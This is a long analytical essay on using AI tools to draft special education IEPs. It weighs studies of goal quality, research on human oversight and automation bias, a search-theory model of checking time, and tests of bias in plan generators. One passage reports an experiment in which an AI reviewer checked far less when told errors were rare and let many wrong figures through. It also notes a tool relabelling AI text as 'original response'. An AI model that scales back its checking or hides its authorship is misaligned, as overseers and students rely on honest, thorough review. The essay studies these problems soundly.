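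Waterfield and her colleagues published a larger comparison in February 2025, with 56 special educators from 22 states. The teachers wrote goals from a student profile covering the student's disability, past performance and areas of need, then had ChatGPT draft goals from the same profile. The researchers compared the two sets on six dimensions, including clarity, measurability and timeliness, and found no statistically significant difference in quality, according to Edutopia. Most of the teachers thought the ChatGPT goals were at least as good as what a special education teacher would have written. Peetz Stephens reports that using ChatGPT took significantly less time, even counting the time teachers spent reviewing and changing its output.

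A result of "no significant difference" does not prove that the two sets were equally good, because a study can miss a modest difference. To show equality, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter, then rule out differences of that size or larger.

The order of the work may also have helped ChatGPT. The teachers had already studied the profile and written their own goals, so they knew what they wanted when they read its version. In a school, the AI draft often comes before the teacher has written anything.

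It also matters who did the rating and what they knew. Blad writes that experienced special educators compared the goals, while Edutopia says the research team did. Neither mentions whether the raters knew which goals ChatGPT wrote. That knowledge could have swayed their ratings in either direction.

All three studies used versions of ChatGPT that are more than a year and a half old. Newer models would probably write goals at least as well, so the studies' age does little to weaken the supporters' case.

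In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) had a newer model, GPT-5.5, draft parents' concerns and goals from 25 transcripts of parent-teacher interviews that another AI model had invented. Two experts corrected the drafts in an average of 2.8 minutes per case, leaving 64% of the fields unchanged. Chen and Ou estimated that the same work would have taken 30 minutes from a blank form, which makes the saving about 90%.

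The experts did not approve everything they saw. But Chen and Ou counted any change of wording as a correction and had no separate list of the errors in each draft. The 36% could therefore include many corrected mistakes or a lot of polishing, and some of the fields the experts left alone may have been wrong.

### What a well-written goal can hide

These studies are reasonable evidence that teachers can use ChatGPT to write goals in less time that score about as well as, or better than, goals they write without it. But review is enough only if teachers also find the problems in a draft, and high scores for goals are poor evidence that they will.

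Rakap scored goals with an instrument that gives one point for each of ten features. These cover whether a skill is useful in daily life, carries over to other settings and people, can be taught by adults in ordinary routines, and can be measured. A rater can judge most of these features without checking the goal against the child's evaluation.

A goal of reading 110 words a minute aloud from a seventh-grade passage is equally measurable whatever the student's current rate. But a student who now reads 108 words a minute would barely have to improve to meet it, while one who reads 40 may not be able to reach it within a year. A rater can tell whether the goal is suitable only by comparing it with the student's current rate. Even then, the AI tool may have put the wrong rate in the present levels, which would make an unsuitable goal look sensible.

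A target of 80% accuracy is also easy to measure, which may help explain why it is so common. Rakap and Balikci cite Diehm's 2017 article *Writing measurable and academically relevant IEP goals with 80% accuracy over three consecutive trials*. Judging by the title, people who write goals were already making fun of the formula before ChatGPT existed. A goal can follow the formula even if nobody has considered what the child can do.

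Goals are also only one part of the plan. The invented seventh-grader's draft has four faults, and only one of them, the repeated 80% target, is in the goals. A teacher could improve every goal and leave the other three faults in place.

Checking was easier in the experiments than it usually is in a school. A teacher working from a short profile can keep most of the facts in mind while she reads a few goals. In her job, those facts may be spread across evaluations, progress data and meeting notes, which sometimes conflict. The finished plan can run to 50 pages, according to Andrea Harkins-Brown of Johns Hopkins University, who told Government Technology that educators must review all AI output with a critical eye. She planned to repeat Rakap and Balikci's trial with elementary teachers of students with learning disabilities. That would show whether goals also improve for other children, but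 not whether teachers can check a whole plan.

Even a count of the errors in finished plans would not measure the share of errors that teachers catch. Suppose a teacher corrects three of the four errors in one AI draft and misses the only error in another. If she adds no errors of her own, both finished plans contain one error, but she caught 75% of the errors in the first draft and none in the second. A low count could therefore come from good review or from a draft that had few errors to begin with. Researchers can separate the two by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many the teachers correct, but none of these studies did so.

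A supporter could fairly answer that the catch rate doesn't matter for any one plan if the final version is good, since only the errors that remain affect the student. But the catch rate becomes important when the drafts get worse, perhaps because a teacher forgot to upload an evaluation or the student has an unusual combination of needs. If she had been relying on good drafts and catching few of their errors, most of the new errors would reach the plan.

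### Compared with an overworked teacher

Supporters think critics are holding AI to a standard that teachers don't meet. Coleman told Peetz Stephens that even if the plans are only of the same quality "in the worst case scenario", teachers still gain time to spend with students. The realistic alternative to an AI draft may be a plan that a tired teacher writes at night, possibly by copying from another student's plan.

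This is the right comparison. If a teacher's plans contain an average of *H* errors when she writes them without AI, then using AI reduces errors whenever *D* × (1 − *c*), the number left after she reviews the draft, is less than *H*. If she typically makes two errors in a plan of her own, an AI draft with four errors would be an improvement if she caught three of them, but would make things worse if she caught only one. Review doesn't have to be perfect, but judging whether it is enough requires rough estimates of these numbers, which the experiments with goals do not provide.

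Coleman's "worst case" is therefore too optimistic. A plan could be better written than before yet contain more false statements, and the studies of goals do not rule this out.

Some errors are also easier to notice than others. When Hawthorne saw another boy's name in her son's plan, she could tell at once that something was wrong. An AI draft might use the right name throughout but describe a need that her son didn't have. In a simple count, each would be one error, even though she would be more likely to catch the wrong name.

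Whether review is enough also depends on who counts as "qualified". The novice teachers in Rakap's study wrote better goals with ChatGPT, but they had less experience for judging its suggestions. Schools with the worst shortages have the strongest workload argument for AI, but they are also more likely to have an inexperienced or unqualified person reviewing the draft. NPR reports that staff turnover is worse in schools that largely serve low-income students.

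A qualified teacher also may not know how an AI tool makes mistakes. EdWeek Research Center surveys, which Peetz Stephens cites, found that in October 2024 almost 60% of teachers had received no training on AI, and that by winter 2025 42% still had none.

Acebu is far better prepared than most teachers. She has a doctorate in instructional technology, is her district's teacher of the year and serves on its AI task force. Her success shows what a skilled teacher can do with a chatbot she customized, but it is weak evidence that a first-year teacher with 35 plans to finish could do the same.

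Supporters could reply that the first-year teacher would also write worse plans on her own, and Rakap's results suggest this is true of her goals. ChatGPT might help her more than it helps Acebu. But she would have to find errors in a draft that is better written than she could yet manage herself, about a child she may have known for only a few weeks.

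## The view that review works only when it is designed, resourced and measured

A school that asks a first-year teacher to approve AI drafts assumes that she can find their errors. Many researchers who study human oversight think an institution should have to show that its reviewers can do this before relying on them. They can accept that a teacher knows her students well and still doubt that she will correct a polished draft at the end of a long day. In their view, a school has to decide what the reviewer should do, give her time to do it, and measure whether the review works.

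### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made this argument about government algorithms before ChatGPT existed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court cases. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All 41 rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, but Green found that they rarely cite evidence that people can.

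He thinks most of the evidence points the other way. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London believed that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States overrode risk assessment tools, but often to detain defendants the tools had recommended releasing.

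The "meaningful" policies generally call for a reviewer who can override the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information. Colorado's newer definition has much the same requirements. Green doubts that any of this reliably helps. People who can override an algorithm tend to do so in the wrong cases, and explanations of its output can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, so a warning on a slide may not be enough for a district that hopes to prevent "cognitive surrender".

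Green also objects that the oversight requirement makes a poor tool easier to adopt. A district that would otherwise reject a drafting tool because it often gets service minutes wrong might accept it because a teacher will check every plan. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm only when people frequently override it, they should improve it or stop using it.

A review requirement can also let an agency promote an algorithm's accuracy, then point to human review when the algorithm is criticized. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm used in deciding what help job seekers receive. When the public objected, the service called the algorithm a "second opinion" that still needed human review. The vendor of an IEP tool could likewise advertise finished plans in minutes while making teachers responsible for every word.

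### Who takes the blame

Detroit police once arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green recounts that representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them that system.

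Elish (2019) had already named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. They thought the system had too much water, because the control room had no direct indicator of the level in a critical tank. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Newspapers mostly blamed the accident on human error.

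Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. Federal investigators found that the software failed to recognize the pedestrian and that automatic braking was off. Yet within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault and did not rule out charging the driver.

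A teacher has much more control than that driver. She can open the evaluation, spend an hour on the draft or throw it away. Elish's concept fits her best when she signs the plan but the district chose the tool, connected it to incomplete records and set aside no time for review. Suppose the seventh-grader with dyslexia loses his speech-to-text software because the tool never received his evaluation. His teacher should have noticed, but blaming her would leave the connection broken for the next student.

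IDEA limits how far a district can shift responsibility to the teacher, because the school remains legally responsible for the plan no matter who reviewed it. The district could still discipline the teacher or blame her in front of the parents. Elish is mainly concerned with this kind of public blame. She does not object to automation itself, which she credits with making air travel much safer.

She also gives a case in which the blame went elsewhere. In the 1980s, a computerized radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Errors in special education plans also tend to be discovered slowly, so a school could usually find out whether the tool, the data or the teacher was at fault, provided it had kept the original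 draft and a record of what the tool received.

Some legal scholars want the law to prevent the scapegoating of reviewers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) concludes that failures are often outside the reviewer's control and that the law should assign responsibility accordingly. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability away from the reviewer altogether.

### Who should have to prove that review works

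Green would keep the human reviewer, but he wants an agency to justify in writing any plan to adopt an algorithm, with evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The agency would test the arrangement on members of the public first, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the written justification, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency would then keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

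For an IEP tool, the elected body could be the school board. Before the district bought a license, the board would see how many errors its own teachers had found in a set of test drafts.

Green's evidence may not fully apply to these drafts. Most of the algorithms he discusses make predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, that a judge cannot check against a document, whereas a teacher can look up whether an evaluation supports 90 minutes of reading instruction. Green also argues that overseeing an algorithm is especially hard because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff, but a teacher usually knows far more about the child than the drafting tool does. Review is therefore more promising for factual claims than for annual goals, which are partly predictions of what a student can achieve.

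Research on other tasks suggests a similar distinction. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies in which people worked with AI. On average, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. They tended to do worse than that on decisions but better on creative tasks, and also better where the AI did not outperform the person. Turning a teacher's notes into present levels is mostly a creative task, while choosing the service minutes is a decision. The comparison is strict, since a teacher with AI could do better than she would alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

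Wilson and colleagues nevertheless side with Green. "Humanwashing" is the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe, and they compare it to greenwashing. They advise readers to ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it.

Review sometimes helps. Green himself cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, where child welfare staff overrode many errors made by a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate. His evidence is therefore a reason not to assume that review will work. He calls it an open empirical question whether a better arrangement could succeed, though he doubts that training and design could fix the problem completely.

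Defenders of human oversight think institutions can make it work if they plan for it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a safety layer that succeeds when it makes harm less likely or less severe. They say an organization must assign particular people to it, train them, and give them time, clear responsibilities and the ability to intervene. They agree with Green that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they lack the power to prevent.

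Gaube and colleagues also distinguish correcting a single output from watching for patterns across many. The seventh-grader's teacher can change his 60 minutes to 90, but she may not know that the tool sets an 80% target for students all over the district. Someone in the district office would have to compare the plans to notice that. Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to several fields and list many questions for researchers to answer. The framework is not yet evidence that organizations that follow it catch more errors.

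In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price recommend regulating "the human-in-the-loop system" as a whole. They argue that regulators should first decide what the person is there to do, then write rules that make it possible. A school could apply this by deciding whether it needs the teacher as an author, an editor or a signatory. If it wants an editor, she needs the source record as well as the draft.

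Green and these defenders mainly disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green would assume that oversight fails until an agency proves otherwise. Requiring that proof is reasonable when a district buys a tool, because the district and the vendor can share the cost of a test. The requirement is much harder to apply to a teacher who already uses ChatGPT on her own, since the district never decided to adopt it. Refusing to license a tool might push more teachers toward chatbots that the district hasn't vetted. For teachers already using chatbots on their own, the district would do better to set aside time for checking now and measure the results as it goes.

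### How long a teacher should check

Even a well-designed review can shrink over time. LexBlog's *AI security: a human in the loop is essential, it's not enough* (2026) warns that the reviewer becomes a bottleneck because AI produces text faster than people can evaluate it. Organizations then cut back the review, sometimes informally, as they come to trust the system.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to estimate how much checking is worthwhile. Solomon Lijo is an independent researcher who works on AI software, and his paper has not been through peer review. His model of checking comes from search theory, which a US Navy research group was using in the 1940s to work out how long to look for something whose location is unknown. It uses four quantities:

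- *q* is the chance that a draft is defective, meaning that it contains something the person responsible for the task would send back.
- *κ* (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair a defect.
- *c* is the number of minutes a missed defect costs later, whoever has to spend them. (It does not stand for the catch rate here, as it did in the earlier comparison with an overworked teacher.)

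If a defect is present, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*). With a *κ* of 15, a teacher has a 63% chance of finding the defect in the first 15 minutes. If she misses it, she has a 63% chance of finding it in the next 15, so her chance of finding it within 30 minutes is 86%. Each extra minute of checking therefore adds less to that chance than the one before.

Finding a defect saves *c* − *R* minutes, because the teacher repairs it now and nobody has to deal with it later. The first minute of checking saves about *q*(*c* − *R*)/*κ* minutes on average. Checking is worthwhile only if that is more than the minute it costs, which means that *q* must be above a threshold:

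*q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

Above the threshold, the teacher should continue until another minute of checking would save less than a minute. The best checking time is:

*V* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†)

If she checks for that long, the share of finished plans that still contain a defect is exactly *q*†.

These results assume that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that the teacher searches steadily without knowing where it is, and that repairs don't introduce new mistakes. They also assume that she tries to minimize the total time spent, including time other people will have to spend. Finally, they assume that she decides in advance how long to check and reads for all of that time, even if she finds something early.

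### Two teachers with the same drafts

Nobody has measured these quantities for IEPs, so the following values are invented. Suppose that 30% of drafts have a defect, which takes 15 minutes on average to find and 10 minutes to repair, and that a missed defect takes 1,200 minutes to remedy. For the seventh-grader, that could be the 18 hours of reading instruction that the school would have to make up, plus two hours of staff time to correct the plan.

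The threshold is 15/1,190, or about 1.3%. A teacher who knows that 30% of the drafts are defective should check each draft for about 48 minutes. She will catch 96% of the defects, so about 1.3% of her finished plans will still be defective.

Her colleague uses the same tool but believes only 3% of its drafts are defective. The same formula gives a checking time of about 13 minutes, in which she catches 58% of the defects, so about 12.6% of her finished plans are still defective.

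| Average per plan | Teacher who believes 30% (correct) | Teacher who believes 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 48 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Repairs | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Later cost of missed defects | 15 minutes | 151 minutes |
| Total | 66 minutes | 166 minutes |
| Finished plans with a defect | 1.3% | 12.6% |

The second teacher looks more productive because she finishes each plan about 36 minutes sooner, which saves her about 21 hours a year on a caseload of 35 plans. But she also sends out four or five defective plans a year, while her more careful colleague sends out about one every two years. Dealing with these defects takes far more time than she saved, and most of that work falls to other people months later. A district that looked only at preparation time, like the 45 minutes reported in Mesquite, would probably encourage the first teacher to adopt the second teacher's approach.

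Lijo calls this the difference between a "stopwatch view" and a "ledger view" of time saved. His paper takes its title from the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

Under the formula, if a better AI tool cut the share of defective drafts from 30% to 10%, the first teacher could check for about 31 minutes instead of 48 and still have defects in 1.3% of her plans, the same share as before. If the second teacher kept checking for 13 minutes, her share of defective plans would fall from 12.6% to 4.2%.

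Making defects easier to find would save the first teacher time and leave defects in fewer of her plans. If she found a defect in 5 minutes on average instead of 15, perhaps because the evaluation was open at the right page, her best checking time would fall to about 21 minutes, and only 0.4% of her plans would still have a defect.

The second teacher could discover her mistake by counting the drafts in which she finds defects. Even with her short checks, she would find defects in about six of her 35 drafts, when she expected about one. If she treated each correction as routine editing without counting them, she might go on believing the 3% figure.

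Skipping review entirely takes much more evidence to justify. To be 95% confident that the share of defective drafts was below the 1.3% threshold, someone would have to check about 240 drafts thoroughly and find no defects. One teacher with 35 plans a year would need almost seven years, and the tool would have changed by then. A district could collect that many in a few months by pooling drafts from its schools.

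### What the formula leaves out

Lijo tested some of his predictions, but only on an AI reviewer. He had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When he told it the true rate, it missed none. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked much less, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference.

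The reviewer also departed from the formula by switching from checking almost nothing to checking everything as the stated error rate rose, rather than gradually checking more. The experiment tested one AI model whose instructions spelled out the trade-off, so it is not direct evidence about teachers. But Lijo proves that, whatever the pattern of search, believing there are fewer errors will never make a person who minimizes expected minutes check longer. This supports the direction of the difference between the two teachers but not its size.

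An IEP draft can also have several defects, and the seventh-grader's has four. If his teacher had a 96% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, she would still miss at least one in about 16% of drafts with four defects. Her colleague, reviewing for 13 minutes with a 58% chance of finding each, would miss at least one in about 89% of them.

The formula also uses a single *κ* for every defect, although omissions are usually harder to find than false statements. More time doesn't always help, since a teacher without the evaluation could check all afternoon and never notice that the speech-to-text software was missing. She might also change something that was right, which the formula doesn't account for.

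The largest gap is the harm to the child. Lijo counts losses in minutes so he can compare them with time saved, but 18 hours of make-up lessons next year may not be worth as much to a struggling reader as 18 hours this year. If nobody ever notices the error, the school provides no make-up lessons and the child bears the whole loss.

Suppose a busy school expects to have to correct only one in ten of the defects its teachers miss. The time it expects to spend correcting each missed defect then falls from 1,200 minutes to 120, which raises the threshold to about 13.6%. The school's best checking time becomes about 12 minutes, and 13.6% of finished plans still contain a defect. These results are almost the same as for the teacher who believed the 3% figure, although everyone at this school knows that 30% of the drafts are defective. Better training about AI errors would therefore not lengthen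 the school's checks. The district would have to require the extra time, or look for missed errors itself so that missing them has consequences for the school.

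## The view that some parts should not be drafted by AI at all

Some people object to having AI propose the content at all, and more time for checking would not satisfy them. They believe people who know the child should decide on the goals and services before any software suggests them. However carefully a teacher reviews an AI draft, it may already have changed what she and the rest of the team consider.

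Some education authorities go further and rule out AI for the whole plan. Education Week (2025) reports that Georgia advised educators in January 2025 not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes like IEPs, partly because parents might see AI-written goals as disconnected from their child's needs. New York City's public schools prohibit AI for IEP development, as well as for grading, discipline and counseling, according to the newsletter ClassCloud. Read literally, either rule would also stop a teacher from using AI to put a finished plan into plainer English, a use that is much harder to object to.

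### How a draft could do harm even after review

Suppose the draft for the seventh-grader with dyslexia lists 60 minutes a week of reading instruction. His teacher notices that the evaluation supports 90 and tells the rest of the team. They discuss how far to go up from 60 and settle on 75. If the field had been blank, they would have had to start from the evaluation. His teacher caught the error, and the team listened to his parents, so this was not predetermination. The draft may still have reduced his instruction by 15 minutes a week, or nine hours over the school year.

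In Rakap and Balikci's small trial, the teachers who used ChatGPT chose a different mix of needs to address, which is some evidence of this kind of framing. The trial doesn't show which mix suited the children better.

Another argument depends on what "individualized" means. If it describes the plan's content, a teacher can meet the requirement by editing a generic draft until it fits the child. But editing may come too late if the word also covers how the plan was made, because someone was supposed to think about this child before choosing the goals. *Endrew F.* gives some support to both readings, because the Supreme Court looked at how well a plan fits the child but also expected careful thought before anyone wrote it.

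Even the second reading by itself doesn't rule out AI drafting, because a team can still consider a child carefully with a draft in front of it. The case for a ban also depends on the claim that drafts tend to replace that thinking, which experiments could test.

In Washington Autism Alliance's *could ai write an iep*, a mother of two gives a "hard no" to the idea of AI writing an IEP. When her son first needed help at school, the family knew about his speech delays but not that he was autistic. An AI tool given only the speech delays would have drafted a plan for those alone. People given the same description could make the same mistake, but they might also meet him and notice that something was missing.

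### The Georgetown tests

The Georgetown law lab tested how two plan generators, MagicSchool and Playground IEP, turn a short description of a student into a plan. *From Chalkboards to Algorithms* (Smith, Obinna and colleagues, 2025) gives the methods and counts behind Mian and Obinna's summary. The researchers wrote 20 prompts, each for a student with a different disability, and generated 200 plans. For each disability, they varied the student's gender, race, grade level and religion and kept the rest of the description identical, so any consistent difference between the plans should come from the detail they changed.

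In one pair of MagicSchool plans for 13-year-olds with autism, the boy's plan described strengths in "subjects related to technology and science", while the girl's mentioned only "strong interests in specific subjects". The prompts listed no interests for either student. In a pair for students with dyslexia, the girl's goal was to plan and write paragraphs with graphic organizers, and the boy's was to read grade-level texts aloud with 90% accuracy.

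Smith and colleagues report that MagicSchool sometimes described boys in terms of achievement and independence, and girls in terms of support tools and emotional regulation. They don't say how often. A few striking boy-girl pairs are weak evidence of bias because these tools also produce different text from the same prompt. If a generator gave a reading-aloud goal to 40% of students with dyslexia regardless of gender, the boy's plan would include the goal and the girl's would not in 24% of pairs.

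The researchers also generated few plans relative to the number of details they varied. Two genders, three racial groups, three grade levels and four religious categories make 72 possible combinations for each disability, but they generated an average of ten plans per disability.

Playground's output showed no trend by race or religion, but gender did seem to matter when the goal was in social science. Plans for girls focused on women's contributions to history, with less emphasis on accommodations for the disability, and a few tests with non-binary students gave a similar result. If that pattern is real, it is more serious than a difference in tone, because students could lose help they need.

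The tests give stronger evidence of inconsistency. Playground never returned the same text twice, even for identical prompts. For a 10-year-old Jewish student with ADHD, one draft let him observe religious holidays without academic penalty. Another offered time for observance only if this did not affect his academic responsibilities. A third had no religious accommodations but included a monthly cultural and religious discussion group. Teachers would rarely need to enter a student's religion, but the same randomness could affect accommodations for ADHD.

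Two teachers would also write different plans for the same child, so variation alone doesn't make a plan bad. But parents can ask a teacher why she chose an accommodation. If the AI tool produced it partly by chance and she left it in, she may have no reason to give.

The tools also filled in missing information with assumptions. When the researchers sent Playground ten prompts that contained only a space, it still produced goals, in one case after stating that it would assume a fifth-grader who needed to work on "Self-Regulation". A teacher could hardly miss that assumption, but she would have more trouble spotting the sensory problems that MagicSchool attributed to students with autism, because they appeared as ordinary facts about the child.

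Playground's design also made it hard to supply or correct information. It limited prompt length and required teachers to choose from preset goal categories. A "refine" button opened another short prompt box, and teachers could not edit individual sections by hand. During testing, the label above the output changed from "AI response" to "original response", which made it less obvious that AI had written the text.

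The most consistent result was MagicSchool's use of an 80% target, which none of the prompts asked for. It appeared in 87% of plans for physical disabilities, 90% for learning disabilities and 88% for mental health conditions. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that people overuse this number too, but they did not count how often, so their figures don't show whether the tool overuses it more than people do.

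MagicSchool matched its accommodations to each disability fairly well. Its dyslexia plans focused on reading and writing support, and its plans for physical disabilities focused on mobility and equipment. This is a strength, but matching accommodations to a diagnosis doesn't ensure that they meet a particular student's needs. The seventh-grader's draft lists sensible accommodations for dyslexia but leaves out the speech-to-text software he needs.

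All these results come from spring 2025. At the time, MagicSchool sent prompts to models from several companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and those companies have since released newer models. The current products may treat students more evenly or less evenly, and finding out would require repeating the tests. Neither Georgetown document includes a reply from either vendor.

### What a teacher cannot see in one plan

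The two dyslexia plans would probably both pass a careful review, because the girl's writing goal and the boy's reading goal would each seem reasonable to the child's teacher. If the tool tended to give girls fewer reading goals, the harm would be clear only to someone comparing many plans.

Suppose an AI generator gave a reading-aloud goal to 50% of boys with dyslexia and 30% of girls with dyslexia. A researcher would need about 93 plans for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A teacher with 35 students, only some of whom have dyslexia, could read every draft in full and still miss it.

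Even if a school district has enough plans to check for gender bias, its students differ in more than gender. If girls' plans had fewer reading goals, someone would still have to check whether the girls' evaluations had recommended fewer. Paired prompts avoid this problem because they describe imaginary students who differ in only one respect. The district or the vendor can therefore look for bias more reliably by testing the tool this way than by reading finished plans.

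Some patterns are easier to notice. If a tool set an 80% target in 88% of plans, a teacher with 35 students would see that target about 31 times a year and might well question it. She could also find random differences by generating the same student's draft three times, but she would normally see only one draft and couldn't tell whether another would have offered more help.

James Basham of the University of Kansas advises teachers to leave out names and race because including them can make biased output more likely, Peetz Stephens reports. This is sensible and has little downside. Gender is harder to hide because the teacher's notes use "he" or "she". Removing it may also lose useful information, since Smith and colleagues point out that some neurological disabilities tend to present differently in boys and girls. A difference between two plans is a problem if it rests on a stereotype, but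 not necessarily if it reflects something about the child.

### CDT's warning about bias and individualization

According to Government Technology, Ariana Aboulafia of CDT warns in *From Personalized to Programmed*, an October 2025 brief, that a barely edited plan based on little information probably breaks IDEA, and that AI-drafted plans may be biased. Students with disabilities are often underrepresented in the data that developers use to train language models, so the models may repeat stereotypes or make inequitable recommendations. Aboulafia says this bias could be "coded into the IEP", where it would affect the services a student receives.

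Aboulafia also told NPR that AI built on pattern recognition is "to a certain extent, inherently incompatible" with a process the law requires to be individualized. Language models do tend toward what is typical, and a child's plan sometimes has to depart from it. But what counts as typical depends on the information the model receives. A model given Casey Celeste's detailed notes is likely to produce much more specific text than one given only "13-year-old with autism". Her point therefore applies best to tools that work from a few words.

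Her evidence on bias mostly concerns AI in general. Educating All Learners Alliance's *Short on Resources, Special Educators are using AI* is similarly general. It says AI may repeat past biases in how people have identified disabilities and may miss subtle things that emerge when an evaluator meets a child.

The Georgetown tests addressed disability more directly. On a 10-point scale, some MagicSchool plans for mental health conditions scored 5 for language about strengths and 9 for language about deficits. Plans for complex neurological conditions scored 7 for both, and plans for physical disabilities, learning disabilities and autism scored 6 for strengths and 8 for deficits. Smith and colleagues think the pattern probably reflects social stigma around mental health. But the prompts necessarily described different conditions, so their wording could also have caused it.

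A teacher can correct demeaning language if she notices it. Education Week reports that only 22% of the teachers in CDT's survey had received training or guidance on AI risks such as inaccuracy and bias. Training could help a teacher spot a demeaning sentence, but not a difference that appears only when many students' plans are compared.

In its brief, CDT suggests that AI could make plans clearer for parents, and that a tool properly trained and tested for bias might recommend useful accommodations. CDT does not conclude that schools should stop using AI for IEPs, but it asks them to tell families in writing, ideally before the meeting, whenever they use AI for any part of the work.

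### Older software, borrowed goals and data summaries

Dawn Fleming-Kendall and others have pointed out that teachers already reuse each other's wording and copy goals from websites. If AI drafting is harmful because teachers start with text they didn't write, its critics should object to those habits too.

In Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs*, the special education law scholar Perry Zirkel compares AI with the software that schools have long used for these plans. He says both save time but may fail to meet a student's individual needs because the technology is limited in customization and accuracy. On this view, AI drafting poses a familiar problem that schools can deal with without a special ban.

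The comparison is fair, but the two kinds of suggestions look different. A drop-down menu shows the teacher several obviously generic goals, while a language model gives her one goal that mentions the student's grade and interests, so it looks as if someone has already adapted it. A menu is also easier to check for bias because anyone can read the whole list, whereas learning what a language model tends to suggest requires sampling its output many times.

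Keeping AI away from goals would also remove help with the part of the plan where experiments have found the clearest benefit. A literature review in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026) lists bias and reduced individualization among the risks, but it also finds that AI may improve the goals that less experienced teachers write. Supporters of a ban therefore have to argue that better-written goals are not worth having if AI has influenced which needs the goals address.

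Mesquite's tool is a compromise if, as the district says, it summarizes data without dictating interventions. That would remove the most direct form of framing, because nobody would start from a suggested number of minutes.

A summary can still influence people by what it includes. Peetz Stephens reports that Amelia Vance, the privacy specialist, once asked an AI tool to help decide which bills to pay first. She later found in its behind-the-scenes records that it was treating her as financially irresponsible, though it had never told her so. Similarly, a school tool that gave too much weight to a bad month of attendance could make a student look unmotivated when he had been ill. His teacher could check the attendance record only if she knew the summary depended on it.

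Mian and Obinna call generating a plan in seconds from limited prompts "flatly inconsistent with the very idea of an IEP", but for schools that use AI anyway, they recommend heavy participation by a person with credentials and training in IEPs, perhaps with a tool that produces outlines instead of prose. They object mainly to the speed and the limited information, so their objection applies less to a teacher who spends an hour working through detailed notes with a chatbot.

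### Where the objection is strong and where it is weak

The case against AI drafting depends on how much is still undecided and whether a reviewer has anything to compare the draft with.

| Part of the plan | What the AI would supply | What a reviewer can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | A classroom or school setting | Evaluation and the team's own judgment |
| Services | Kinds of help and weekly minutes | Evaluation and the team's own judgment |
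| Goals | Priorities and targets for the year | Current data and a judgment about likely progress |
| Accommodations | A list of supports | Evaluation and experience in class |
| Present levels | An account of what the student can do | Source record |
| Plain-language summary | Simpler wording | The plan the team agreed on |
| Formatting | Layout | The plan the team agreed on |

The objection is strongest for placement, which determines how much of the day a child spends in regular classes, and for services. These are decisions for the team, and the records may support more than one answer. A reviewer can't look up the right one, so an AI suggestion can influence the result more. Goals also require judgment about which needs come first and how much progress to expect.

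The objection is weakest for formatting and for summaries of a finished plan. Paul Stone, the California teacher, has used AI to turn complicated data into simple summaries for parents, according to NPR. A summary can contain mistakes, which may mislead a parent who reads nothing else. But a teacher can compare it line by line with the original, and it doesn't change the decisions in the plan.

Accommodations fall between these extremes. An AI-drafted list may remind a teacher of something useful, and she can reject what doesn't fit. But the list may also look complete when it isn't, so the case for AI is stronger if she uses it to add ideas to her own list.

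*AI And Writing IEPs*, from the Association of Wisconsin School Administrators (AWSA), draws a slightly different line. It accepts AI for organizing information, generating draft language and aligning goals with present levels, but reserves decisions for the IEP team. Drafting and deciding are hard to separate because the language of a goal includes its target. A teacher who asks AI only for better wording may get back a goal with "with 80% accuracy" added, which is a decision about what to expect of the child.

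Present levels are the hardest part to classify. They are mostly factual, so a teacher can check them against the source record, and AI could save time by writing them up. But the team bases the rest of the plan on them. If a district let AI write the present levels but not the goals, the false claim that the seventh-grader is sensitive to noise could still reach his team, which might then write its own goal about coping with noisy classrooms.

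## Whether reviewers catch errors in experiments

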